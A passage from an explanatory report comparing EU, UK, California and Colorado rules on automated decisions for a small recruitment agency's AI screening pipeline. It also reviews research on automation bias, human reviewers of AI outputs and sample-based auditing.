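In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That would weaken the objection that the agency could read its 400 applications itself, but the applicant's contract would still be with somebody other than the agency. The AI omnibus of July 2026 was a separate bill and left Article 22 unchanged. Firms have to follow the existing article unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

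### The United Kingdom's right of challenge

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The UK rules cover much the same decisions as the EU rules. The ICO's draft guide, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, describes them as decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Review by someone who sees only a score is therefore less likely to count as meaningful.

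According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes the change in the UK rules on fully automated decisions as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The agency may therefore run its pipeline unattended in the UK without obtaining consent or showing that automation is necessary. Whatever its size, it must tell applicants about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention when they ask for it, and let them contest the outcome.

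Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* contrasts the more relaxed rules for ordinary data with the more onerous ones for special category data, which includes information about health, religion and trade union membership. A decision based even partly on special category data generally needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest. CVs often contain such data. For example, an applicant may explain a gap in employment by mentioning cancer treatment, or list a post at a mosque. If the scoring step marks down the gap, the stricter rules may apply without the agency realising. Removing such details before scoring would help, though the removal step will sometimes fail.

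On 31 March 2026 the ICO published its draft guidance and a report on automated decisions in recruitment. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the report draws on the regulator's engagement with more than 30 employers and identifies critical deficiencies in safeguards, risk assessment and transparency. Many of the employers relied on solely automated decisions without recognising it. These employers are too few to show how common the mistake is across the economy, but it is easy to make. A recruiter who interviews every shortlisted candidate may believe that people make the hiring decisions, even though nobody has looked at the candidates the software rejected.

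An employer that wrongly believes a human made the decision will not tell applicants that it was automated or how to challenge it. Chambers advises employers either to accept that their decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, or to make sure that a person is meaningfully involved.

The ICO consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May, and Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer. A firm should check for that version before relying on details of the draft. The duties apply whether or not the guidance is final, because they come from the Act.

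### California's thresholds

California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, so they cover only businesses that meet at least one of the Act's three thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists these as annual gross revenue of about $28 million, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, and more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

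The agency is probably exempt, provided that it doesn't sell its candidate database. It is almost certainly below the first two thresholds, since it turns over €400,000 and receives about 20,800 applications a year. A recruiter earns its fees by passing people's details to employers, which could count towards the third, but California law doesn't generally treat a disclosure as a sale if the individual directs the business to make it, and applicants send their CVs to reach an employer.

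The rules apply to covered businesses that use technology to substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing and lending. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" would not meet the analysis requirement.

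A covered business must give notice before using the technology and, on request, explain how the technology processed the person's information and what output it produced. The business must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, unless the technology is a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate. A large employer with a pipeline like the agency's might therefore have to explain its rejections but not reconsider them.

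### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a system's output has a "material influence" on "consequential decisions" in areas including employment, housing, lending and insurance. An output has material influence if it is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The duties still apply when a human reviews the decision, as long as the output affects the outcome.

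The agency's pipeline clearly meets this test because the score determines who is rejected. The agency could avoid the test by dropping the scoring and the cut-off, which could also qualify it for the AI Act's exception for narrow tasks. The bill excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. The covered areas do not include refunds, but deciding which of the web shop's customers may pay in instalments would probably count as a financial or lending service.

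Because the agency built its own pipeline, it is a provider under the AI Act. Its duties are lighter under the Colorado bill, which defines a developer to exclude anyone who builds a system for internal purposes and doesn't make it available to others. The agency therefore has only a deployer's duties in Colorado.

The agency must first notify applicants that it uses automated decision-making technology, which it can do with a prominent statement on the application page. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must give them a plain-language description of the decision and the part the software played. The applicant can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and can request "meaningful human review" to the extent "commercially reasonable". The agency must keep records showing its compliance for at least three years.

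The bill requires the reviewer to be trained, to have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and not to default to the system's output. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for the agency means the original CV. They also need enough information to understand the system's intended use and limitations, the kinds of input it uses, and the main factors behind the output.

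Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the duties to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and publish a statement about high-risk systems. The new law has no such exemption, but it drops those duties for everyone. Small firms must still notify applicants and handle appeals, as they would have under the old law.

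The attorney general adopted the implementing rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's newsletter that quotes the adopted text. The rules were not yet final on 3 December. They require a firm to confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

Enforcement may take longer. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the earlier law in federal court, and the National Law Review reports that the court stayed enforcement in April at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. Staney says the stay also covers the new law and lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. After that, only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A firm normally has 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature funded the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time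 post for this work in 2026–27, so an isolated mistake by a tiny firm is unlikely to attract much attention.

### The agency under all four laws

The table assumes that the agency has applicants in each place and that its pipeline still rejects people with nobody looking.

| Law | Does it cover the agency? | Would a person who properly considers every case remove the duties? | What can a rejected applicant demand? | Are small firms exempt? |
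|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Yes, and it probably forbids the pipeline without valid consent | Yes, those under Article 22 | Human intervention, a hearing for their view, a chance to contest, an explanation | No |
| UK: Articles 22A–22D | Yes, but it allows the pipeline with safeguards, and more strictly for special category data | Yes | Information, a chance to make representations and contest, human intervention | No |
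| California | Probably not | Yes | From a covered firm: an explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal unless the hiring exception applies | Yes, below all three thresholds |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Yes | Only if the firm can show that the output had no material influence | A description of the decision, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable | No |

The same pipeline is therefore probably unlawful in Ireland and lawful with safeguards in Northern Ireland. An agency that recruits on both sides of the border could run two versions, or offer everyone a choice between automated and human screening.

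### What is commercially reasonable for three people

The phrase "commercially reasonable" comes closest to a concession for small firms in Colorado's law. According to the law firm Seyfarth, deployers were to weigh several factors under the draft rules of August 2026, none of them decisive: the kind of review, the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of examining the primary evidence, the firm's size and capacity, cost and technical feasibility, and the availability of qualified reviewers. The draft included a presumption in favour of review where someone had been severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need.

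A rejected job application will rarely meet that last description, and the agency's size counts in its favour. The other factors mostly point towards review. The CV is on file, reading it takes little time, and it will often settle the matter at once, as it would for the nurse whose registration the pipeline dropped. All three staff are recruiters, so the agency can hardly claim to have no qualified reviewer.

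The likely workload makes refusal even harder to defend. Suppose the pipeline rejects 300 of the 400 weekly applicants and each review, including the reply, takes 30 minutes.

| Share of rejected applicants who ask for review | Reviews a week | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 12% | 36 | 18 |
| 20% | 60 | 30 |

Reading all 300 rejected applications at six minutes each would take 30 hours, as long as reviewing requests from a fifth of the rejected applicants. Review on request therefore saves time if fewer than a fifth ask for it. If 1% or 5% asked, three people could manage. If 12% asked, the agency could reasonably argue for giving priority to some requests, such as those that identify a specific error, but its small size would be a weak reason to refuse every request.

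Independence need not be a major obstacle. In Seyfarth's summary, the August draft called for a reviewer who, where feasible, was independent of the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate. Nobody at the agency made the original decision, but the colleague who wrote the scoring instructions and chose the cut-off comes closest, so one of the other two should do the reviews. A sole trader has no colleague to do them, and the words "where feasible" seem to allow for that.

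Staney reports that under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in the review, so the agency's reviewer would have to read the CV itself, not an AI summary. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required regular monitoring of the inbox by someone with the knowledge and ability to process requests. Applicants had to be able to send a request at any hour, but the inbox did not have to be staffed around the clock.

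### The advantage of a token reviewer

If duties begin only when no human takes part, the easiest way to avoid them is to add a human who does very little. An agency employee could click "approve" on 300 rejections in 25 minutes, at five seconds each. If that counted as human involvement, the agency would not have to provide notices, explanations or appeals. Applicants would get the same decisions as under an openly automated system but lose the right to challenge them.

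The temptation to falsely claim that a human takes part in decisions is strongest in the EU, where a firm that admits to full automation may have to shut down its pipeline. In the UK, a firm that admits this now only has to provide safeguards, so it has less to gain from pretending. This is an advantage of the UK's reform, but the reform also weakened protection for people who don't want software to make decisions about them at all.

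Regulators mainly define human involvement by what the reviewer does. The EU guidelines and California's three-part test both require the reviewer to consider relevant information and have the power to change the result, and UK law requires the involvement to be meaningful. These tests are sound, but outsiders can't easily apply them, because a rejected applicant can't tell whether somebody considered the decision for ten minutes or approved it in five seconds.

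Colorado's adopted rules, as Staney describes them, shift the burden of proof to the firm. They presume that a score or ranking influenced a decision if the firm reviewed it before or while deciding. The firm can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees the AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

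Business groups object to this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in July that the test should be whether reviewers have the practical ability and authority to override the software, however often they agree with it. Crenshaw (2026) repeated the argument for the Chamber in October in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The October draft presumed that the software influenced a decision if its output was consistent with the outcome, and Crenshaw wrote that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool, which would give firms less reason to review at all.

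Crenshaw is right that a reviewer's agreement with the software doesn't show whether the review was genuine, since a good reviewer and a good tool should usually agree. Nor does the authority to override, which an employee who clicks through in five seconds may fully have. Records of time spent and documents opened are better evidence, and Colorado's rules allow a firm to present them, but keeping them is a burden on small firms, which seldom do so. The rules also accept evidence that the firm made a decision inconsistent with the output, which could tempt a reviewer to overrule the software occasionally for show.

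It makes sense for the three-person agency to accept that Colorado's law applies. Claiming that the score didn't matter would be false, and documenting that claim would take more work than sending the notices.

### Review on request, and the people who never ask

Review on request suits a small firm because it directs limited staff time to decisions that somebody has reason to think are wrong. That person often has information the pipeline lacks, for example that her nursing registration is current. However, this kind of review helps only people who know that a decision was made, suspect a mistake, find the procedure and think it worth the trouble.

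US health insurance has some of the best figures on how often people challenge decisions. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed federal data on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. In 2023 insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. Appeals were rarer in the plans sold to individuals through the federal website HealthCare.gov, where consumers contested fewer than 1% of denied claims that year and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered.

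For Medicare Advantage, the figures imply that about 306,000 refusals were reversed, or 9.6% of the total. More than 2.8 million refusals were never contested. If those were as likely to be reversible as the contested ones, appeals would have reversed another 2.3 million. If they were a tenth as likely, the number would be about 230,000. The true figure could lie outside that range, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and appeal data don't cover those who don't appeal. A reversal does not always prove an error, since doctors often send in missing paperwork with the appeal. Many of the original refusals also involved human staff, so these are not error rates for AI.

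Even so, a firm that receives few complaints can't conclude that it makes few mistakes. If the agency wrongly rejects 15 people a week, 12% of them ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those cases, the agency fixes between one and two of its 15 mistakes. Job applicants may well ask for reviews less often than patients do, because a rejected applicant knows only that somebody else might have been better, whereas a patient knows what treatment she was refused and often has a doctor to argue for her.

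Better notices could raise the rate. In Contestability's comment on Colorado's rules, *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that a right to human review requires more than an invitation to appeal, because people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. Colorado's August draft met much of this need. It required notices to give the main reasons in specific terms and rejected formulas such as "internal standards". If incomplete information led to the outcome, the notice had to state this and list what was missing. In one of the draft's examples, an applicant removed from the pool before interview needs to supply an employment history and all current professional licences.

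If such a notice said that the agency had found no current nursing registration, the nurse would know at once that something had gone wrong and could respond with a single document.

If a language model scores each CV from 0 to 100 and a later step prompts it to explain the score, the explanation may be plausible without describing what produced the score. Under the August draft, a deployer that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons was in breach. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* concludes that a tool would be unusable for employment decisions in the state if its vendor couldn't supply those reasons. The agency can avoid the problem by awarding fixed points for extracted facts, such as 20 for a required licence, so that its software can list the points an applicant lost.

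A successful challenge can also reveal mistakes that affected other people, because a pipeline tends to repeat its errors. Suppose a pipeline drops the same foreign certificate from 20 nurses' CVs and each nurse has a 5% chance of challenging the result. The chance that at least one nurse challenges it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If each nurse has a 1% chance, it falls to 18%. The agency can use that one challenge to correct the other 19 results only if it searches its records for those nurses. None of the four laws expressly requires the reviewer to do so.

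## How well people review AI decisions

The recruitment agency could have a person check the pipeline's decisions before they reach applicants. Even at five minutes each, reading all 400 weekly applications would take 33 hours. It would take just under seven hours at one minute each, and just over one hour at ten seconds each. A three-person firm can find one hour a week for this, and perhaps seven, but not 33. Unless review is somebody's main job, each application will get about a minute at most, and the value of the review depends on what people notice in that time.

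### Omission and commission

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, explains that psychologists divide the mistakes automation bias causes into two kinds. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong output, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

A recruiter who sees a score of 31 and confirms the rejection of a well-qualified nurse commits an error of commission. A colleague who opens only the files the pipeline marked as uncertain, and so never sees the nurse's, commits an error of omission. Showing the original CV next to the score may prevent the first error but not the second, because the colleague never opens the nurse's file.

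This research began in aviation. In 1999 Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task. Students with a reliable but imperfect automatic aid missed events that students without it usually caught, and some followed the aid's wrong instructions even though their instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that experts and novices both over-rely on automation, as do teams and individuals. They found complacency mainly where other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do for anyone running a very small firm.

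### Why people miss rare faults

People monitoring for occasional signals get worse at spotting them within about the first half hour, according to studies going back to wartime work on radar operators. A recruiter who checks 300 rejections in one sitting will probably review the last hundred less accurately than the first hundred. Shorter sessions help with this decline, but not with the difficulty of spotting rare faults.

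In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-ray images of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, offers an explanation. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each file is. These impressions vary randomly around an average, which in this example is two standard deviations higher for faulty files than for sound ones. The reviewer flags every file above a threshold, choosing the threshold that produces the fewest errors overall.

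| Share of cases that are faulty | Faulty cases in 400 | Share of faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 84% | 32 |
| 10% | 40 | 46% | 6 |
| 2% | 8 | 17% | 1 |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in every row. Only the threshold changes, because when almost every file is sound, a slightly odd one is probably sound too. Real reviewers don't calculate this, but months of uneventful checking shift their threshold in the same direction. Bauer makes a related point about the AI Act, that people gradually lose the ability to override a system when it works well.

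The threshold also depends on which errors the reviewer most wants to avoid. If she treats a missed fault as ten times as bad as a false alarm, then in the model she flags 58% of the faulty cases in the bottom row instead of 17%, but also raises about 14 false alarms. An owner can therefore help a reviewer catch more faults by telling her that needless queries are welcome, provided the owner still welcomes them when they arrive.

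### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

People often generalise about automation bias from one medical study. In that randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Bauer cites this as a sign that the AI Act's requirement for overseers to stay alert to automation bias fails in practice.

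Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. The researchers counted an error as automation bias if the clinician had been right unaided but went wrong when the AI was wrong. This accounted for 132 of the 290 errors made with AI help, or 45.5%. But in 833 of the 8,000 readings with AI help, the clinician correctly diagnosed a scan they had got wrong alone. The error rate fell from 12.8% without the AI to 3.6% with it.

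The cases where the AI was wrong, about 9% of the readings, matter more for oversight. The clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about 67% of those cases, compared with 77% when they read the same scans unaided. The 67% figure is a fair estimate of their reviewer sensitivity, although they were making diagnoses with advice, not checking finished decisions. It was enough for the clinicians and the AI together to be right about 96% of the time, compared with 91% for the AI alone and 87% for the clinicians alone.

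The clinicians were well placed to catch the AI's errors. The researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes, displayed its confidence with each diagnosis, and warned them against relying on it completely. The errors were also fairly common, and most of the clinicians were used to reading scans for this injury. Even so, all the clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. Asking reviewers is evidently a poor way to learn whether they rely on a system too much.

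### Screening applicants with biased advice

Experiments on hiring are closer to the agency's work, and their results are worse. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people in the United States a series of job descriptions, each with five CVs. Four candidates were qualified and had CVs of equal quality; two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview, or about a minute for each qualified candidate. The researchers chose this limit to match the time pressure on real recruiters.

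For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose a mostly white shortlist about half the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the bias was milder and more realistic, the AI favoured white candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. The advice also influenced participants who called it poor.

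Because the qualified candidates were equally good, nobody who followed the AI's advice picked a worse one. Its suggestion was a reasonable way to break a tie in any single shortlist, and the discrimination was visible only across many shortlists. The participants were also paid online volunteers with no stake in the hire. The experiment therefore shows how easily reviewers pass on a bias that can't be seen in any individual file. It provides little evidence of how often they would miss an error they could find by checking the original CV, such as a nurse's dropped registration.

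Professionals did no better at stopping discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

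The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and the discriminatory model predicted performance better on the researchers' data, so they had some reason to follow it. A recruiter whose fees depend on placements has a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness where the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The agency's reviewer would have the same difficulty if told to "use your judgement".

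### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

A person who can overrule a pipeline can also overturn its correct decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse. It did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people.

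Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. The combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included that second comparison, and they varied widely, so the average can't be used to predict what will happen at a particular firm. In the knee study, for example, the combination did better than either alone.

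A firm that already runs an unattended pipeline needs to know whether the pipeline does better with a reviewer or without one. Suppose the pipeline is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer recognises and corrects a share *s* of those, and she wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct decisions. Review then changes accuracy by

*e* × *s* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In the knee study, the AI was wrong in about 9% of cases, and reviewers caught 67% of its mistakes and wrongly changed 0.7% of its correct decisions. This gives the gain of more than five percentage points over the AI alone. The more accurate the AI, the fewer correct decisions a reviewer can wrongly change before she lowers accuracy. If the agency's pipeline were wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who caught two-thirds of the mistakes would raise accuracy as long as she wrongly changed fewer than 3.5% of the correct decisions. If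 it were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer would have to wrongly change fewer than 0.7%.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but the agency shouldn't. A recruiter who wrongly lets an applicant through wastes half an hour on an interview, whereas one who confirms a wrongful rejection may deprive somebody of a job. If the reviewer can overturn rejections but cannot reject anyone the pipeline has passed, most of the mistakes she introduces will do little harm. The agency could accept slightly lower overall accuracy in exchange for fewer wrongful rejections.

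### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. If that is right, requiring a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, because buyers and officials assume that somebody will catch its mistakes. It also shifts the blame from those who built or chose the system to the employee who approved its output.

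Both effects could appear in a small firm. An agency may worry less about a screening product's error rate if the vendor promises that "a recruiter always decides". When the rejected nurse complains, the obvious person to blame is the recruiter who approved 300 rejections that week, although the agency didn't give her enough time to read them. The web shop's owner has no subordinate to blame, but her software supplier can still blame her by citing the manual's instruction to check every refund.

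The hiring experiments support the premise that reviewers often fail. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which works within the European Commission, also concluded from the study of HR and banking staff that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. But the knee study shows that trained people who know the task, have the evidence in front of them and expect mistakes can catch most of them.

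Green proposes that an institution that wants to use an algorithm should first justify using it at all, then produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. Green wrote about governments, which can commission studies and hold public reviews. A three-person agency can do neither, but it can give a reviewer 50 old applications, ten of which contain known mistakes, and count how many of the ten she finds. If she finds three, her approval provides little assurance, and the agency should not describe her to applicants or clients as a safeguard.

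### Remedies and their measured effects

Defenders of human review argue that reviewers fail because firms train and equip them badly. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of literature reviews, found that the reviews mostly recommend remedies and seldom assess whether they work. Experiments that test the remedies give mixed results.

Warning people about AI errors changes their behaviour more than their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to use an AI dashboard to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two posts. Each task included three planted mistakes. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title, much as the agency's pipeline failed to carry over a nurse's registration. In the first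 task, participants who had read a warning about errors opened an average of 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with eight in the control group.

People who had read the warning did not pick significantly better applicants, but participants averaged more than four correct picks out of five, so there was little room to improve. Those who had read the warning rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7. A warning that makes reviewers more confident without making them more accurate could do harm. Participants who checked more detail tended to pick better applicants, whichever instructions they had.

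Experiencing a system's errors seems to reduce people's reliance on it more than being told about them. Kupfer and colleagues describe earlier experiments on industrial process control in which people who encountered system errors during training relied on the system less afterwards. They suggest building deliberate errors into a decision tool and pointing them out when a reviewer misses them. Planted errors also make faults less rare, which should counteract the drift in the threshold. The agency could add five altered applications to each week's queue, as long as its software keeps them from reaching clients and the reviewer can't recognise them by some telltale feature.

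Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Flight-simulator studies found less of it when people were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. Kupfer and colleagues told one group that data protection law made them responsible and that they would have to explain their choices, but found no significant effect on checking or accuracy. They suggest that the type of accountability may matter, since earlier research found improvement only when people were accountable for how they decided, not for how the decision turned out. This is a reason for the agency to ask a reviewer which documents she opened rather than blame her for each mistake that surfaces.

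Another remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other interface features that force people to stop and think, in an experiment with 199 participants. The features reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The larger drawback for a small firm is time, because a recruiter who must judge a CV before seeing its score has to read the CV. If she does this for every applicant, the agency is back to 33 hours a week.

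Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more with generative AI when it gave explanations, but this is an association across different experiments, and the AI was often right. OR Manager's *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias* (2023) reports on an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, half of them with explanations of the AI's decisions. According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, clinicians were less accurate when the model was biased, and the explanations did not significantly offset that loss. At the agency, a fluent paragraph about why an applicant scored 31 could make a mistake more convincing. A link to the line in the CV that the pipeline used would be more helpful, because the reviewer can check it.

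An interface can also hide the AI's answer where it is likely to mislead. In a simulation using their own data, the knee researchers estimated that this would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not test it on new readings. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that hiding answers helps when the person is better at the task than the model, but that showing all of them is preferable when the model is better. A firm would therefore need to know whether its reviewer or the model is better at the task before using this method.

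These results partly answer Green's objection, since reviewers can improve. But the more promising methods require preparation or reading time, and quicker ones, such as a warning or a reminder of responsibility, have shown little effect on the decisions themselves.

### Deciding each case or auditing the system

Most of these experiments test people who take part in each decision. An auditor reviews only a sample, so she doesn't have to work as fast as applications arrive. The agency could give her five hours to review 20 applications, or 15 minutes for each. Fifteen minutes is long enough to read the CV and reach her own decision before looking at the pipeline's.

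An auditor can also find faults that don't show in any single file. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, nobody could have recognised the AI's bias from one shortlist, but anyone who counted the recommendations over a few dozen would have seen it. The results from Gaudeul and colleagues also support checking the system as a whole. Letting professionals overrule the discriminatory model did not prevent discrimination, whereas replacing it with the fair model reduced gender bias, though not bias by nationality.

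Auditing usually comes too late to help the people whose files are checked, and it doesn't eliminate automation bias. An auditor who looks at the score before the CV will tend to agree with it, and after ten weeks without finding an error, she will expect to find none in the eleventh. But because an audit covers 20 files instead of 400, the agency can have the auditor judge each CV independently before seeing the score, which it can't do for every applicant.

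Faas and colleagues found that people asked to check an AI's exam grading wanted a clear role, insight into how the system decides, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. An audit with a written question, such as "does the pipeline lose foreign licences?", gives reviewers a clearer role and a more meaningful contribution than a queue of approvals does. The agency's staff can discuss their findings with each other, but a sole trader would need an accountant, a friend in the same trade or a paid outsider to talk to.

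### From the cockpit to the phone

The shop owner will probably review decisions through a notification like "Refund £80 to customer? Approve / Decline". No experiment described here tested anything like it. The basic tendencies probably apply to the owner too, since researchers have found them in students, pilots, clinicians and HR staff, but the percentages don't. A clinician reading scans has years of training, can see the whole image and the patient's history, and is doing nothing else at that moment, while the owner may be driving, serving a customer or putting a child to bed.

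*Beyond Automation*, which concerns doctors, argues that people cannot meaningfully supervise a system if they lack the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge it. The owner has the authority, and more knowledge of her products and regular customers than any model has. But a notification deprives her of time and information. To judge the refund, she needs the customer's message, the order and perhaps a photograph of the broken item, and if these are three taps away, she will often decide without them. She may also lack independence, because the refund comes out of her own money.

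Differences in feedback make the comparison even less favourable. A surgeon who operates on a knee finds out whether the scan was read correctly. The shop owner will hear from some of the customers whose refunds she wrongly declined, but not from those who give up and buy elsewhere, or from fraudsters whose refunds she should have refused. The agency hears even less about the people it rejects. Without this feedback, a reviewer can't learn which of her approvals were mistakes, even after years of reviewing.

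Reviewers outside the laboratory also choose what to look at. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, decide job by job whether to consult its AI recommendations, often based on how difficult they think the job is. The shop owner will make similar choices when she gets alerts on her phone, opening the strange cases and approving the routine ones without opening them. This saves time, but it leaves her open to errors of omission, since she won't see mistakes in cases that look routine.

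The number of notifications may matter more than their design. If the pipeline sends an owner 30 refunds a day to approve and one is wrong every few days, she is working under the conditions in which people miss the most errors, and she will soon be approving refunds from her lock screen without reading the details. If it sends her three a day, each with the message and the order attached, and one is usually wrong, she has a reason to read them.

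## Checking a sample of decisions

When an auditor reads 20 of the recruitment agency's 400 weekly applications, the value of her work depends on how much they reveal about the other 380. She is looking for faults, meaning wrong decisions, such as a rejection that a recruiter would overturn after reading the CV. Software should pick the 20 at random, because an auditor who picks them herself will tend to choose files that look interesting or quick to check.

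### What a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of decisions is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of drawing at least one faulty decision is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including a faulty decision if 5% of all decisions are faulty, and an 18% chance if 1% are.

To be 95% sure of seeing at least one fault, the agency would have to read 59 cases if 5% of cases have faults, or 299 if 1% do. At 15 minutes each, 299 cases take about 75 hours.

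The agency can use the same formula to estimate how high the fault rate could be when it finds no faults. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the fault rate at which a sample of *n* cases would have only a 5% chance of containing no faults. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* cases without a fault, the upper 95% bound on the fault rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

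If a week's sample of 20 cases contains no errors, the rule gives an upper bound of 15% on the error rate, and the exact figure is 14%. The agency could be making more than 50 wrong decisions a week and still occasionally see a sample with no errors. After 15 weeks without an error, or 300 cases, the bound falls to 1%, as long as the pipeline hasn't changed during that time.

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of decisions unless the sample is a large part of that total. A company with 40,000 applications a week also needs 299 cases, which is less than 1% of its weekly total but three-quarters of the agency's. If the agency cares only about one particular week, 211 cases are enough, because they are more than half of that week's total. Small firms therefore have to check a larger share of their decisions, and a fixed percentage is a poor rule for them. A shop that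 checks 10% of its 50 weekly refunds reads five, and has a 23% chance of seeing a fault if 5% are wrong.

### Faults the reviewer misses

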